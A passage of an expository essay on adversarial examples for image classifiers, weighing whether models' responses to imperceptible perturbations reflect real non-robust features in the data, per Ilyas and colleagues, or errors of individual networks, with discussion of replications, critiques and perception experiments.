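# Do models' responses to differences people cannot see reveal categories of their own?

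## What it means to tell things apart and to put them in a category

An adversarial example is an input, usually a picture, that someone has altered by a small calculated amount so that a machine-learning model gives a different answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard example, a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern of noise added. The noise was computed for GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. It changed each colour value by at most about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. People see the same panda in both pictures, but GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda and the altered one a gibbon, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

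The same kind of change works on many pictures besides the panda. A year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had searched for such altered copies on several networks and found one for every image they tried. AlexNet, an earlier classifier, labelled one set of photographs correctly before the change and as "ostrich" after it.

"Gibbon" is the wrong answer to what animal is in the picture, but it is harder to say what that answer reveals about the network. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, raises the possibility that a network trained to recognise birds has really learned some alien set of images that leaves out many obvious birds and includes many things that are obviously not birds. The network would then have a category of its own, which happens to match the human one on ordinary photographs. But it might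 instead have the human category and make mistakes in applying it, or apply it using evidence that people never use. Choosing among these readings requires distinguishing the ability to tell two things apart from the ability to put them in different categories, which everyday speech treats as the same.

### Measuring a small change

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, is a list *x* of 268,203 numbers, which programmers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. An adversarial perturbation is a second list of the same length, computed to alter a model's output. Adding it to *x* gives the adversarial example *x′*.

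Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on its norm, a single number for its size. The maximum norm is the greatest change to any one value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. These norms can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* that turning one pixel from black to white has a Euclidean norm of about 1.73. Its maximum norm is the largest possible. Moving every value in the 299-by-299 photograph by one level out of 255 has a greater Euclidean norm, about 2.03, but a maximum norm of only 0.004. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm that the experimenter allows, so interpreting a budget requires knowing which norm it refers to.

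A targeted perturbation steers the model towards a chosen wrong label *t*, such as "gibbon". Under the maximum norm the problem is

$$\min_{x'} \; L(x', t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^m .$$

Here *m* is the number of values in the picture, and *L* is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives label *t* little probability. The search covers every legal picture within the budget and keeps the one for which the model gives *t* the highest probability. Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest change that makes the model give a chosen label. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues is cruder and needs no target. It calculates whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss on the correct label, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases it.

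One explanation for why such a faint change can matter is that its effects add up. Suppose part of a network adds up *n* input values, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average size *w*. If every value moves by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the total rises by ε*wn*. The maximum norm of the change is still ε however many values the picture has, but the effect on the total grows with *n*.

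### Two ways of dividing the same pictures

Discrimination means responding differently to two stimuli. A category groups many different stimuli as the same kind and separates them from others. A light meter that gives different readings for two white walls discriminates between them, but deciding which walls count as cream requires a further rule. People can tell two pandas apart and still recognize both as pandas.

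In studies of machines, it is easy to confuse telling things apart with putting them in different categories. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) borrows the detection threshold from experimental psychology and applies it to a classifier, distorting a picture step by step until the model first gives a false label. The paper treats that step as the point where the model detects the difference. But the numbers inside a network, and the probabilities it assigns to each label, can shift long before the top label changes, so the paper's threshold marks a change of category rather than the smallest difference the model can detect.

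Mathematics has a cleaner notion for categories, the equivalence class, which is a set of inputs treated as the same for some purpose. A relation of sameness yields such classes only if it meets three conditions. Every input must be the same as itself. If *a* is the same as *b*, then *b* must be the same as *a*. And if *a* is the same as *b* and *b* is the same as *c*, then *a* must be the same as *c*. This last condition, transitivity, keeps the classes from overlapping. "Has the same label as" meets all three, so a classifier with a thousand labels divides all possible pictures, including television static and blank frames, into at most a thousand classes.

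People who sort pictures with the same list of labels also divide them into groups, though less neatly, because they disagree with one another and need somewhere to put pictures that fit none of the labels. Allowing for this, we can compare the human division with the model's and look for pairs of pictures on which they differ. Either people group two pictures that the model separates, as with the panda and its altered copy, or the model groups two pictures that people separate.

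Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched for pairs of pictures that a model puts in the same category but people tell apart. The method required a minimum change to each picture, where adversarial methods usually set a maximum, and the model's label had to stay the same. It succeeded on nearly every picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The objects became coloured noise, while the network kept the original label at a confidence close to 1. The evidence about people is thin, since only five took part in the pilot. Most of the measurement relies on a second network that was not used to make the pictures, and its accuracy fell to 48.5 per cent. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, have firmer human data for the same kind of mismatch. They used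 model metamers, which are synthetic stimuli that match a natural picture or sound inside a network but that people often cannot recognise.

A category has to hold things together as well as keep them apart, and ordinary adversarial perturbations give direct evidence only of keeping apart. The search stays close to the original picture, where people still see the same thing, and stops when the model's label changes. Comparing the picture with its altered copy can therefore only reveal a case in which the model separates what people group. When a model labels an altered panda a gibbon, the picture does share a label with photographs of real gibbons, which people would never group with it. But this is weak evidence that the network treats the altered panda and the gibbons alike in any other way, because a classifier with a fixed list of labels has to give some other name to whatever it no longer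 labels a panda.

### What "invisible" can mean

Writers on the subject use loose terms for how small these changes look. Szegedy and colleagues describe theirs as "hardly perceptible" in one place and "imperceptible" in another, and Guo and colleagues call a change with a Euclidean norm of 1 "barely noticeable". Such words can mean at least three different things.

In the weakest sense, people cannot see a difference if they do not notice it when they look at the picture. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people a series of bird photographs and asked whether each one had been altered. At a budget of 1/255 under the maximum norm, people almost always missed the alteration. At 4/255 they spotted it more often than not, and at 8/255 more than 80 per cent of the time. An ordinary ResNet50 network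 correctly named 73.72 per cent of the unaltered birds, but only 0.15 per cent of the birds altered at 1/255 (its robust accuracy).

However, a yes-or-no answer depends partly on how ready someone is to say yes. A person with a vague sense that something is off may still answer no. Psychologists avoid this problem with a forced choice, which *Artificial mental phenomena* (2019) describes as a procedure where the subject must pick one of two answers even if neither seems right. To test detection this way, an experimenter shows someone an original and its altered copy and asks which is which. Someone who is right only half the time over many trials is guessing, which would support the stronger claim that people cannot detect the change.

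Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured thresholds on the panda image with a method that falls between these two. Their 42 participants used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different, and could go back to the unaltered picture at any time. For a pattern made by the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, the median stopping point works out to an average change of about four levels out of 255 per colour value, compared with about one in the original demonstration. A typical attentive viewer would therefore probably not report the change in the original demonstration, although this experiment used a different network to compute the pattern and let each participant decide what counted as noticeable.

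The same study shows that a limit on the size of a change does not by itself establish that people cannot see it. The experimenters altered 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. At equal strength, the two changes are the same size by every norm of this family. People needed a median strength of 62 levels to notice the scattered change and only 37 to notice the one around the eyes.

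A change can also be easy to see without affecting what the picture shows. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), 18 people compared originals with altered copies side by side, using a rating scale with separate grades for "imperceptible" and "perceptible, but not annoying". Annoyance is not quite the same as a change in what the picture shows, but the scale allows for a difference that people detect and do not mind. In a better example, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixel values of handwritten digits by a quarter of their full range, which is easily visible. They remark that people can read such images without difficulty, but a simple classifier got 99.9 per cent of them wrong.

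To show that a model departs from human categories, it is enough that people would still call the picture a panda, even if they can see the noise. But the claim that a model responds to differences people cannot perceive requires a forced-choice test, and few of the experiments cited for it include one.

### Three greys

Pictures that people cannot tell apart do not form classes, because matching is not transitive, so a model that separates two such pictures is not thereby splitting a class. Suppose three grey patches have lightness 0, 0.7 and 1.4 on some scale, and an observer detects a difference only when it is at least 1. The middle patch matches both of the others, since it differs from each by 0.7, but the observer can tell those two apart because they differ by 1.4. Sorting the greys into groups of matching patches would mean putting the middle one with both of its neighbours while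 keeping those neighbours apart. The same problem would arise for an observer with sharper eyes, using greys that lie closer together. A perturbation budget does not define classes either, because it sets a neighbourhood around each picture, and the neighbourhoods overlap.

Labels avoid this problem. If anything below 1 is labelled dark and everything else light, the patches at 0 and 0.7 are dark, the patch at 1.4 is light, and no patch is both. But 0.7 and 1.4 now have different labels although the observer cannot tell them apart. Any rule that splits a continuous range in two will give different labels to some patches the observer cannot tell apart, because the boundary has to fall between close neighbours.

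The panda example needs explaining because of where the network's boundary between panda and gibbon runs. Nobody regards the photograph as a borderline case, yet the boundary passes within one brightness level of it, and other boundaries pass close to every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. Giving different labels to two pictures that look identical is not by itself a sign of error or of alien categories. Szegedy and colleagues themselves claim only that tiny changes do not "normally" alter the class of an image.

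There are four competing explanations of why models respond to differences people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes these responses to non-robust features, which are real patterns in the data that predict the label on ordinary pictures. People do not pick up these patterns, and a perturbation within the budget can reverse them. A second explanation is that the responses are bugs, wrong answers that belong to one trained network and reflect no pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that Preetum Nakkiran has built adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. A third is that the patterns are repeatable but are artefacts of how a processing method interacts with the data, so they need not correspond to anything about pandas or gibbons. The fourth is that people respond to the same patterns,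 but too weakly to show it under normal viewing. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested this by showing pictures briefly to 38 people and making them choose between two classes.

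## The view that models detect real patterns people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues attribute many adversarial examples to non-robust features. In those cases, a network that changes its answer would be responding to something true about the pictures it learned from. Most researchers had treated adversarial examples as aberrations that arise either because a picture contains so many values or because of accidents in one training set. On that view, better training methods and more data should remove them.

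They argue that ordinary training adjusts a network to give the right label as often as possible, regardless of how it does so. People know that ears and a tail matter for recognising a cat, but the network starts without that knowledge. If some faint texture accompanies the label "cat" as reliably as ears do, training does not favour the ears.

In a blog post on the same work, Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a planet called Erm. Its inhabitants are blind except when they look at one collection of tiny images, which they spend their lives sorting into ten arbitrary categories. They name the patterns that help them, such as the "toogit", which indicates a "1", and the "gab", which indicates a "4". One day they find a human research paper in which a classifier answers "4" after someone adds a gab to a "2". The answer seems right to them, and they are puzzled that the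 humans think the two images should get the same label.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. The number might measure how furry the picture looks, or how strongly it contains a pattern that nobody can see. To keep the mathematics simple they use two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other, and they rescale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if, for some ρ greater than zero,

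$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho .$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over pictures and labels of the kind in question. The product *y·f(x)* is positive when the sign of the feature agrees with the label, so a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average.

A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an adversary has done its worst. For some γ greater than zero,

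$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma .$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of perturbations the experimenter allows, for example all those up to a certain Euclidean norm, and "inf" is the lowest value that any of them can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so under the worst allowed perturbations it disagrees with the label on average.

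Suppose, for example, that two features each take the value +1 or −1, and that each has the same sign as the label in 90 per cent of the pictures of either class. Both have an average agreement of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so they are equally good evidence on unaltered pictures. If the budget lets an adversary shift the first feature by at most 0.3, its agreement is still 0.5 in the worst case, so it is robust. If the same budget allows a shift of 2 in the second feature, its agreement can fall to −1.2, which makes it non-robust.

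Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that a floppy ear still indicates a dog after small changes to the pixels, but that such changes can hide a very faint pattern that indicates the class, or make it resemble the pattern of another class.

The classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total as its output. In the simplest case, ordinary training raises the average agreement between this total and the label. That agreement depends only on how useful each feature is, so ordinary training gives a feature no extra weight for being robust. Adversarial training does, because it replaces each picture with the perturbed version on which the classifier does worst. A classifier that relies on features that a perturbation can reverse then does badly in training.

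Ilyas and colleagues are not satisfied with the earlier explanation that many tiny changes add up to a large effect. They grant that attacks that assume this linear behaviour work well, but note that other adversarial examples violate the assumption and that less linear networks have not turned out to be more robust.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

If perturbations alter patterns that really predict the label, another network should be able to learn something useful from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They first trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the correctly labelled pictures. Then they chose a target class for each training picture and perturbed the picture towards that class. Each perturbation had a Euclidean norm of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values. They replaced the original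 label with the target class, so a picture that looks exactly like a bird might now have the label "cat". Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, and tested it on the CIFAR-10 test set, with unaltered pictures and correct labels.

They chose the targets in two ways. In the random-label version, each picture received a random target, so its visible features were almost unrelated to its label. In the fixed-shift version, each class received the label of the next class in a fixed order, so all birds were labeled "cat" and all cats "deer". This is a harder test because the visible features are consistently misleading. A network that learned from them would call a new picture of a bird a cat.

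The network trained on random labels got 63.3 per cent of the ordinary test pictures right, and the one trained on shifted labels got 43.7 per cent. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and a network trained on the correct labels reached 95.3 per cent. The two networks also scored 55 and 44 per cent on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the results do not depend on peculiarities of the ordinary test pictures.

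The experiment also worked on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals. The scores were 87.9 per cent with random labels and 64.4 per cent with shifted labels, against 96.6 per cent with correct ones. These scores may be less impressive than they look, because the group "dog" covers 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes used. If the test set has equally many pictures from each class, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58 per cent. The results on CIFAR-10 are easier to interpret because its ten classes are equal in size.

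For the fixed-shift version, Ilyas and colleagues also scored the new network against test labels shifted in the same way as the training labels. It agreed with the shifted labels on only 16.2 per cent of pictures, compared with 43.7 per cent for the true labels, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on everything visible in the pictures. When they computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the new network agreed with the true labels on 5.8 per cent of pictures and with the shifted ones on 65.5 per cent. Their account predicts this reversal, because a small perturbation rarely changes an adversarially trained network's answer and so adds little that predicts the target class.

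The new network was trained on pictures of birds that had been faintly perturbed and labelled "cat", yet it then recognised cats in unaltered test pictures. Something in the perturbations must therefore also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. If the perturbations had exploited only a quirk of the first network, the second would have learned that quirk, which would not have helped it classify unaltered pictures.

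The online journal *Distill* invited comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commentators independently reproduced the result. No attempt at replication failed. The replications confirm that networks can learn from the perturbations, but whether they rely more on these than on visible features depends on the details of the attack. One of these commentators, Nakkiran (2019), ran the fixed-shift version in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, with perturbations limited to 8/255 under the maximum norm. His network agreed with the true labels on 23.7 per cent of pictures and with the shifted ones on 40.4 per cent. With a Euclidean limit five times the original, agreement was again higher with the true labels, at 33.2 per cent against 27.3 per cent.

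### Removing the non-robust features

The relabelling experiment keeps the non-robust features and makes the visible ones useless. Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite, a "robustified" dataset that contains only robust features, as far as possible. Ordinary training on this data should produce a network that perturbations cannot easily fool.

Nobody can simply list the features in a photograph and delete some of them, so the method relies on a network that adversarial training has already made robust. The last layer before the network's answer holds a set of numbers, its activations, and these serve as the features that the network uses. For each training picture *x*, the procedure starts from another training picture chosen at random. It then adjusts this second picture, over 1,000 small steps, until it produces nearly the same activations as *x*:

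$$\min_{x_r} \; \| g(x_r) - g(x) \|_2 .$$

Here *g* turns a picture into the activations of that last layer. The finished picture *x_r*, a model metamer of *x*, is given the same label as *x*. Any feature that the robust network does not use should keep roughly the value it had in the starting picture. Since that picture was random, the feature should no longer predict the label.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. They then trained new networks on both datasets by ordinary methods and tested them on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, with and without perturbations. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network labelled correctly. The limits on perturbation size are measured in the Euclidean norm.

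| How the network was trained | Unaltered pictures | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary training, robustified pictures | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary training, control pictures | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing the pictures alone raised accuracy at the smaller budget from about 4 to 48 per cent. The control shows that not every dataset made this way has the same effect. It is also a second example of a network learning from patterns that people miss. The control pictures tend to look like the random pictures they started from, so most of their labels seem wrong to people, but a network trained on them classified nearly 88 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly.

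Networks trained on robustified data are still much less robust than adversarially trained ones, especially at the larger budget. Ilyas and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a difference between the robustified pictures and ordinary ones. At the smaller budget, their network got 77 per cent of perturbed pictures right on its own training set, 62 per cent on new pictures put through the same procedure, and 48 per cent on ordinary test pictures. They also say they cannot guarantee that the procedure removes every feature the robust network ignores. An adversarially trained network determined what the new pictures contained, so the experiment does not offer a way to get robustness without adversarial training. It does show that changing the data can make ordinary training produce a more robust network.

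### Why a perturbation fools more than one network

A perturbation computed on one network often fools another with a different design and different training pictures. This transfer is much easier to explain if both networks have learned the same non-robust features from similar data than if each has its own accidental weaknesses, because a perturbation that reverses shared features should affect both.

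Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation with networks of five designs. They trained one network of each design on the fixed-shift pictures, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on the ordinary test set. High accuracy means that the design readily learns the non-robust features that the ResNet-50 uses. They also trained one network of each design on correctly labelled pictures and counted how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled it. Designs with higher accuracy in the first test were also fooled more often in the second. The same was true when they counted only cases in which the second network gave the specific wrong label that the perturbation was designed to produce.

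Five designs are a small sample, and a third property, such as how well a design learns in general, could affect both measures. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team's reply to the comments in *Distill*, adds another case. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that rarely transfer, and a network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true labels, as the trend among the five designs would predict.

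### Faint traces of visible features

The perturbations in the random-label experiment might contain weak versions of features that people do see. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Perturbations can shift it by only 0.1, so it is robust. When the experimenters assign labels at random, the feature has no relation to the labels. But perturbing every picture towards its new label shifts the feature by up to 0.1, upwards for pictures labelled "cat" and downwards for those labelled "dog". The feature then weakly predicts the label, and a network could learn to use it. That network would do well on ordinary pictures, where the feature takes its full values, without having learned any feature that people cannot see.

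In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much of the accuracy could come from this source. He took ten features from a linear classifier that had been made robust, and confirmed by calculation that they met a standard of robustness within a Euclidean norm of 0.25. He then trained another linear classifier on the random-label pictures using only these ten features, and it classified 23.5 per cent of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88 per cent, and treats it as a minimum because more complex robust features might account for more.

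The total of 88 per cent in the comparison appears to be the result for Restricted ImageNet. The corresponding result for CIFAR-10 is 63.3 per cent, so robust features could account for a larger share than Goh's figures imply. However, random guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy, so not all of the 23.5 points are evidence of leakage.

The fixed-shift version avoids the problem because its robust features start out strongly tied to the wrong label, and a small perturbation cannot reverse them. When Goh ran the same test on it, his classifier scored 6.81 per cent, worse than guessing. He concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the version's 44 per cent accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues accept his criticism of the random-label version and reply that this concern was one of their main reasons for designing the fixed-shift one. They still regard the random-label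 result as evidence that perturbations change real features and that networks can learn from labels that look meaningless. The claim that non-robust features are enough by themselves rests on the fixed-shift result.

### One network copying another

Wallace (2019) offers a more general explanation in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. In both versions of the experiment, a trained network determines how each picture must change to fit its new label. The new pictures and labels therefore contain information about that network, and a second network trained on them may just recover part of what the first one learned. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation, and usually do it on purpose by training one network to imitate another.

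To show that perturbations are not needed, Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, so it still made many mistakes and got just 63.1 per cent of the test set right. He had it label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures, with the first network's wrong labels, got 49.7 per cent of the test set right.

Wallace also used two collections that have nothing in common to a human viewer, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. He had a network that recognised the digits with 99.1 per cent accuracy label the clothing as digits, so that a dress might become an "8". He then trained a second network only on the clothing pictures and these labels. It recognised 91 per cent of real handwritten digits, and 94.5 per cent after he had adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match the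 digits.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that Wallace has largely restated their own hypothesis. Their experiment works when the two networks have different designs, so the second cannot be copying the first one's internal weights. It can, however, copy the features that the first network uses. If adversarial perturbations affected only features that are useless on new pictures, the second network would learn those useless features and do badly on the test set. They interpret Wallace's mislabelled photographs in the same way. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field as a frog. A second network trained on such labels will also associate green with frogs, and will often be right.

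They also deny that enough labels from a network will always reveal how it works. A few well-chosen points can fix the boundary of a linear classifier, but a deep network is far more flexible, and another group had failed to reconstruct one from its outputs on random noise. Nakkiran's perturbed pictures are a closer comparison. The first network's outputs matched the labels on those pictures too, but training on them did not recover that network's boundaries.

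The reply succeeds on the narrower question of whether the copied features are useful, because a model can classify new pictures accurately only if its features apply to them. In one of his own examples, Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, trained a small network to memorise them, and then trained a second network on perturbed points with the wrong labels. The second network labelled 23 of the original 32 points correctly, even though the labels followed no pattern. But it was tested on the same points that the first network had memorised. Copying can pass on a memorised accident as well as a real pattern, and only a test on new cases, such as the one that Ilyas and colleagues used, can distinguish the two.

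Wallace's results do weaken a different inference, that good performance after training on labels that look wrong shows that a model has learned invisible patterns. The model may have learned something easy to see, such as a green background. The case for invisible patterns depends on the design of the fixed-shift experiment, where the visible features point to the wrong class and only the small perturbation points to the right one.

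### What the original team concedes and maintains

The paper's title says that adversarial examples are not bugs, and its introduction calls vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise well. Engstrom and colleagues later clarified that they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples can never be bugs. They accept that overfitting to a limited training set can produce them, as can the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions. They also had not meant to claim that the data alone is responsible, since a dataset may contain useful non-robust features that only some kinds of network can learn.

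This second concession allows for causes inside the network. Oscar Deniz, an engineer at the Universidad de Castilla-La Mancha, told Communications of the ACM that he thinks the problem lies in current forms of machine learning, not in the data. More recently, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) investigates whether attacks exploit interference between features that a network stores in shared dimensions.

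The team also grants that its formal definition is too loose. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that it covers a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues answer that such mixtures could not have produced their results. Perturbing the pictures would reverse only the useless part, so the useful part would be paired with the wrong label in the fixed-shift training set, and a network that learned from it would fail on ordinary pictures. Their experiments therefore support a stronger claim than the definition expresses, but the team leaves a more exact definition to future work.

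Proponents of this view argue that standard attacks reverse features that help classify new pictures, so fixing bugs will not be enough to remove adversarial examples. They also argue that a network can do well on ordinary test pictures after learning from data in which people find nothing meaningful. They hold that no single ingredient of training, such as the network's design or the method of adjusting its weights, fully explains the vulnerability, because networks with all the usual ingredients became considerably more robust when they learned from the robustified pictures.

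Adversarial examples need not all have the same cause. The fixed-shift result shows that some perturbations contain real evidence for their target class, but it doesn't show what proportion do. It also leaves open whether such evidence belongs to a category of the network's own, since people chose the classes in CIFAR-10 and labeled its pictures.

### Why they call vulnerability "human-centric"

Ilyas and colleagues argue that people introduce the distinction between robust and non-robust features when they decide which changes should not matter. Predicting labels does not require a network to ignore changes in pixel values just because they are small. Ilyas and colleagues develop this idea mathematically for two classes whose data points follow overlapping normal (bell-shaped) distributions.

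Suppose each picture has just two measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first alone gives the right answer about 84 per cent of the time and the second alone about 98 per cent, so an accurate classifier will rely heavily on the second. But a shift of 0.4 is enough to move the second measurement from one class's average to the other's, while the first would have to shift by 2.

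Whether a shift of 0.4 is small depends on how one measures distance. It is small under the Euclidean norm, which treats both measurements alike. In standard deviations, the same shift is four in the second measurement but only 0.4 in the first. The Mahalanobis distance extends this scale to several measurements at once. For data of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues prove that vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances. Vulnerability is lowest, for a given total variance, when the data spreads out equally in every direction. Adversarial training reduces the mismatch by making the classifier treat each measurement as if it varied more than it does. This adjustment is proportionally largest for measurements that vary little, so the classifier relies on those less.

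Adversarial training therefore adds a human preference to the data. It can also discard useful evidence, which helps explain why the adversarially trained network in the table got 90.83 per cent of unaltered pictures right, compared with 95.25 per cent for the ordinary one. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that this loss is not necessarily bad. He argued that the lower figure is probably a more realistic measure of the network's performance if people expect it to recognise pictures as they do.

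The blog post calls adversarial examples "a purely human-centric phenomenon". That is too strong, because the team has conceded that some of them are bugs. When a perturbation contains nothing that predicts the target class on new pictures, the data don't support the network's answer, whichever measure of distance between pictures people care about.

The argument also affects how researchers can explain a network's answers. A common kind of explanation is a map of the picture that marks the pixels with the most influence on the answer. For ordinary networks these maps often look like noise, and researchers have devised ways of smoothing them or otherwise making them easier to interpret. But if the network relies partly on non-robust features, some of the apparent noise may belong to the true explanation. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation of an ordinary network must either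 include such features, and be partly meaningless to people, or leave them out, and misrepresent how the network reached its answer. Because tidying the map cannot solve this, they argue that developers who want explanations that are both accurate and meaningful to people have to change the training so that the network relies on features people can recognise.

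## The view that the responses are errors of one trained network

The opposing view is that the responses are errors caused by accidents in one network's weights. We could then learn something from them about one training run but nothing about pandas or gibbons, so we would have no reason to look for a category behind them. This view is somewhat plausible at first because a network can be extremely sensitive to tiny changes without having learned any meaningful pattern.

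### A large response from meaningless weights

Many networks take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs. Suppose a score is the sum of these inputs, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.01, and that coin tosses decided which weights are positive and which are negative. This score measures nothing. Now move every input by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score. The total change is

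$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 5.9 .$$

If the inputs move up or down at random, most of the effects cancel out. The typical change is then

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 0.015 ,$$

which is almost 400 times smaller. If a classifier turns the score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a shift of 5.9 can take the probability of "gibbon" from 5 to 95 per cent. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by less than half a percentage point.

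The argument comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who call the effect "accidental steganography" because the score follows whatever signal lines up with the weights, even if the picture contains much stronger ones. Their experiments on handwritten digits show the same contrast between chosen and random directions. One network got 89.4 per cent of perturbed digits wrong. Training with random noise of the same maximum size made almost no difference, with error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent for two kinds of noise, but adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent. The experiments also suggest that a confident label is poor evidence that the network has found anything in the picture. When an ordinary digit classifier was given pictures of random noise, it assigned some digit a probability above one half in 98 per cent of cases, and 45 per cent of these answers were "5".

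In many deep networks, the output is exactly a weighted sum of the inputs within each region of possible pictures, but the weights change from one region to the next. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treats the network as roughly linear between a picture and its altered copy. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a strict version of this assumption, that both pictures lie in the same region, and found that they do not. The path between them also crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. Small effects can still add up across several regions, however, if the weights in those regions point in similar directions.

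The calculation also does not explain transfer. If a second score has weights set by separate coin tosses, a perturbation computed for the first score typically shifts the second by about 0.015, no more than random noise would. If the two sets of weights instead have the same sign for 60 per cent of the inputs, the shift is about 1.2. A perturbation can therefore transfer only if the two networks have something in common.

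Goodfellow and colleagues propose that networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. They tested this by computing perturbations on a deep network and giving the altered digits to two simpler models. When the deep network and a nearly linear model both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for the deep network and a much less linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal explains only some of the shared mistakes. Their account also departs from the idea that the errors are accidents of one network. They write that the weights are similar "simply because machine learning algorithms are able to generalize", which means that something in the data would have to determine the weights.

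The same paper tested whether adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks, which should disappear when many networks are averaged. Twelve networks with different random seeds classified digits together. Perturbations computed on one of them produced an error rate of 87.9 per cent in the group, compared with 91.1 per cent for perturbations computed on all twelve. These perturbations were large and easily visible, so the result may not apply to the faintest ones. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that adversarial examples are always peculiar to one network.

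### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

Although ordinary perturbations often transfer, Nakkiran found a way to make ones that do not. He suspected that the usual search adds real evidence for the target class as a side effect. Aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, for example, so a search that turns "dog" into "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer. To avoid this, he trained ten other networks of the same design from different random starting weights, and searched within the budget for a picture *x′* that minimises

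$$L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[\,L(f_i, x', y)\,] .$$

The first term is low when the attacked network *f* gives the target label *t*. The second is the average loss of the other networks *f_i* on the correct label *y*, so it is low when they still classify the picture correctly. The search therefore favours changes that fool *f* but not the other networks.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 under the maximum norm, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6 per cent of the time. On a newly trained network that had not been used in the search, they produced the target label only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary perturbations. The gap was larger with a Euclidean budget of 2.5, at 1.7 against 82.5 per cent.

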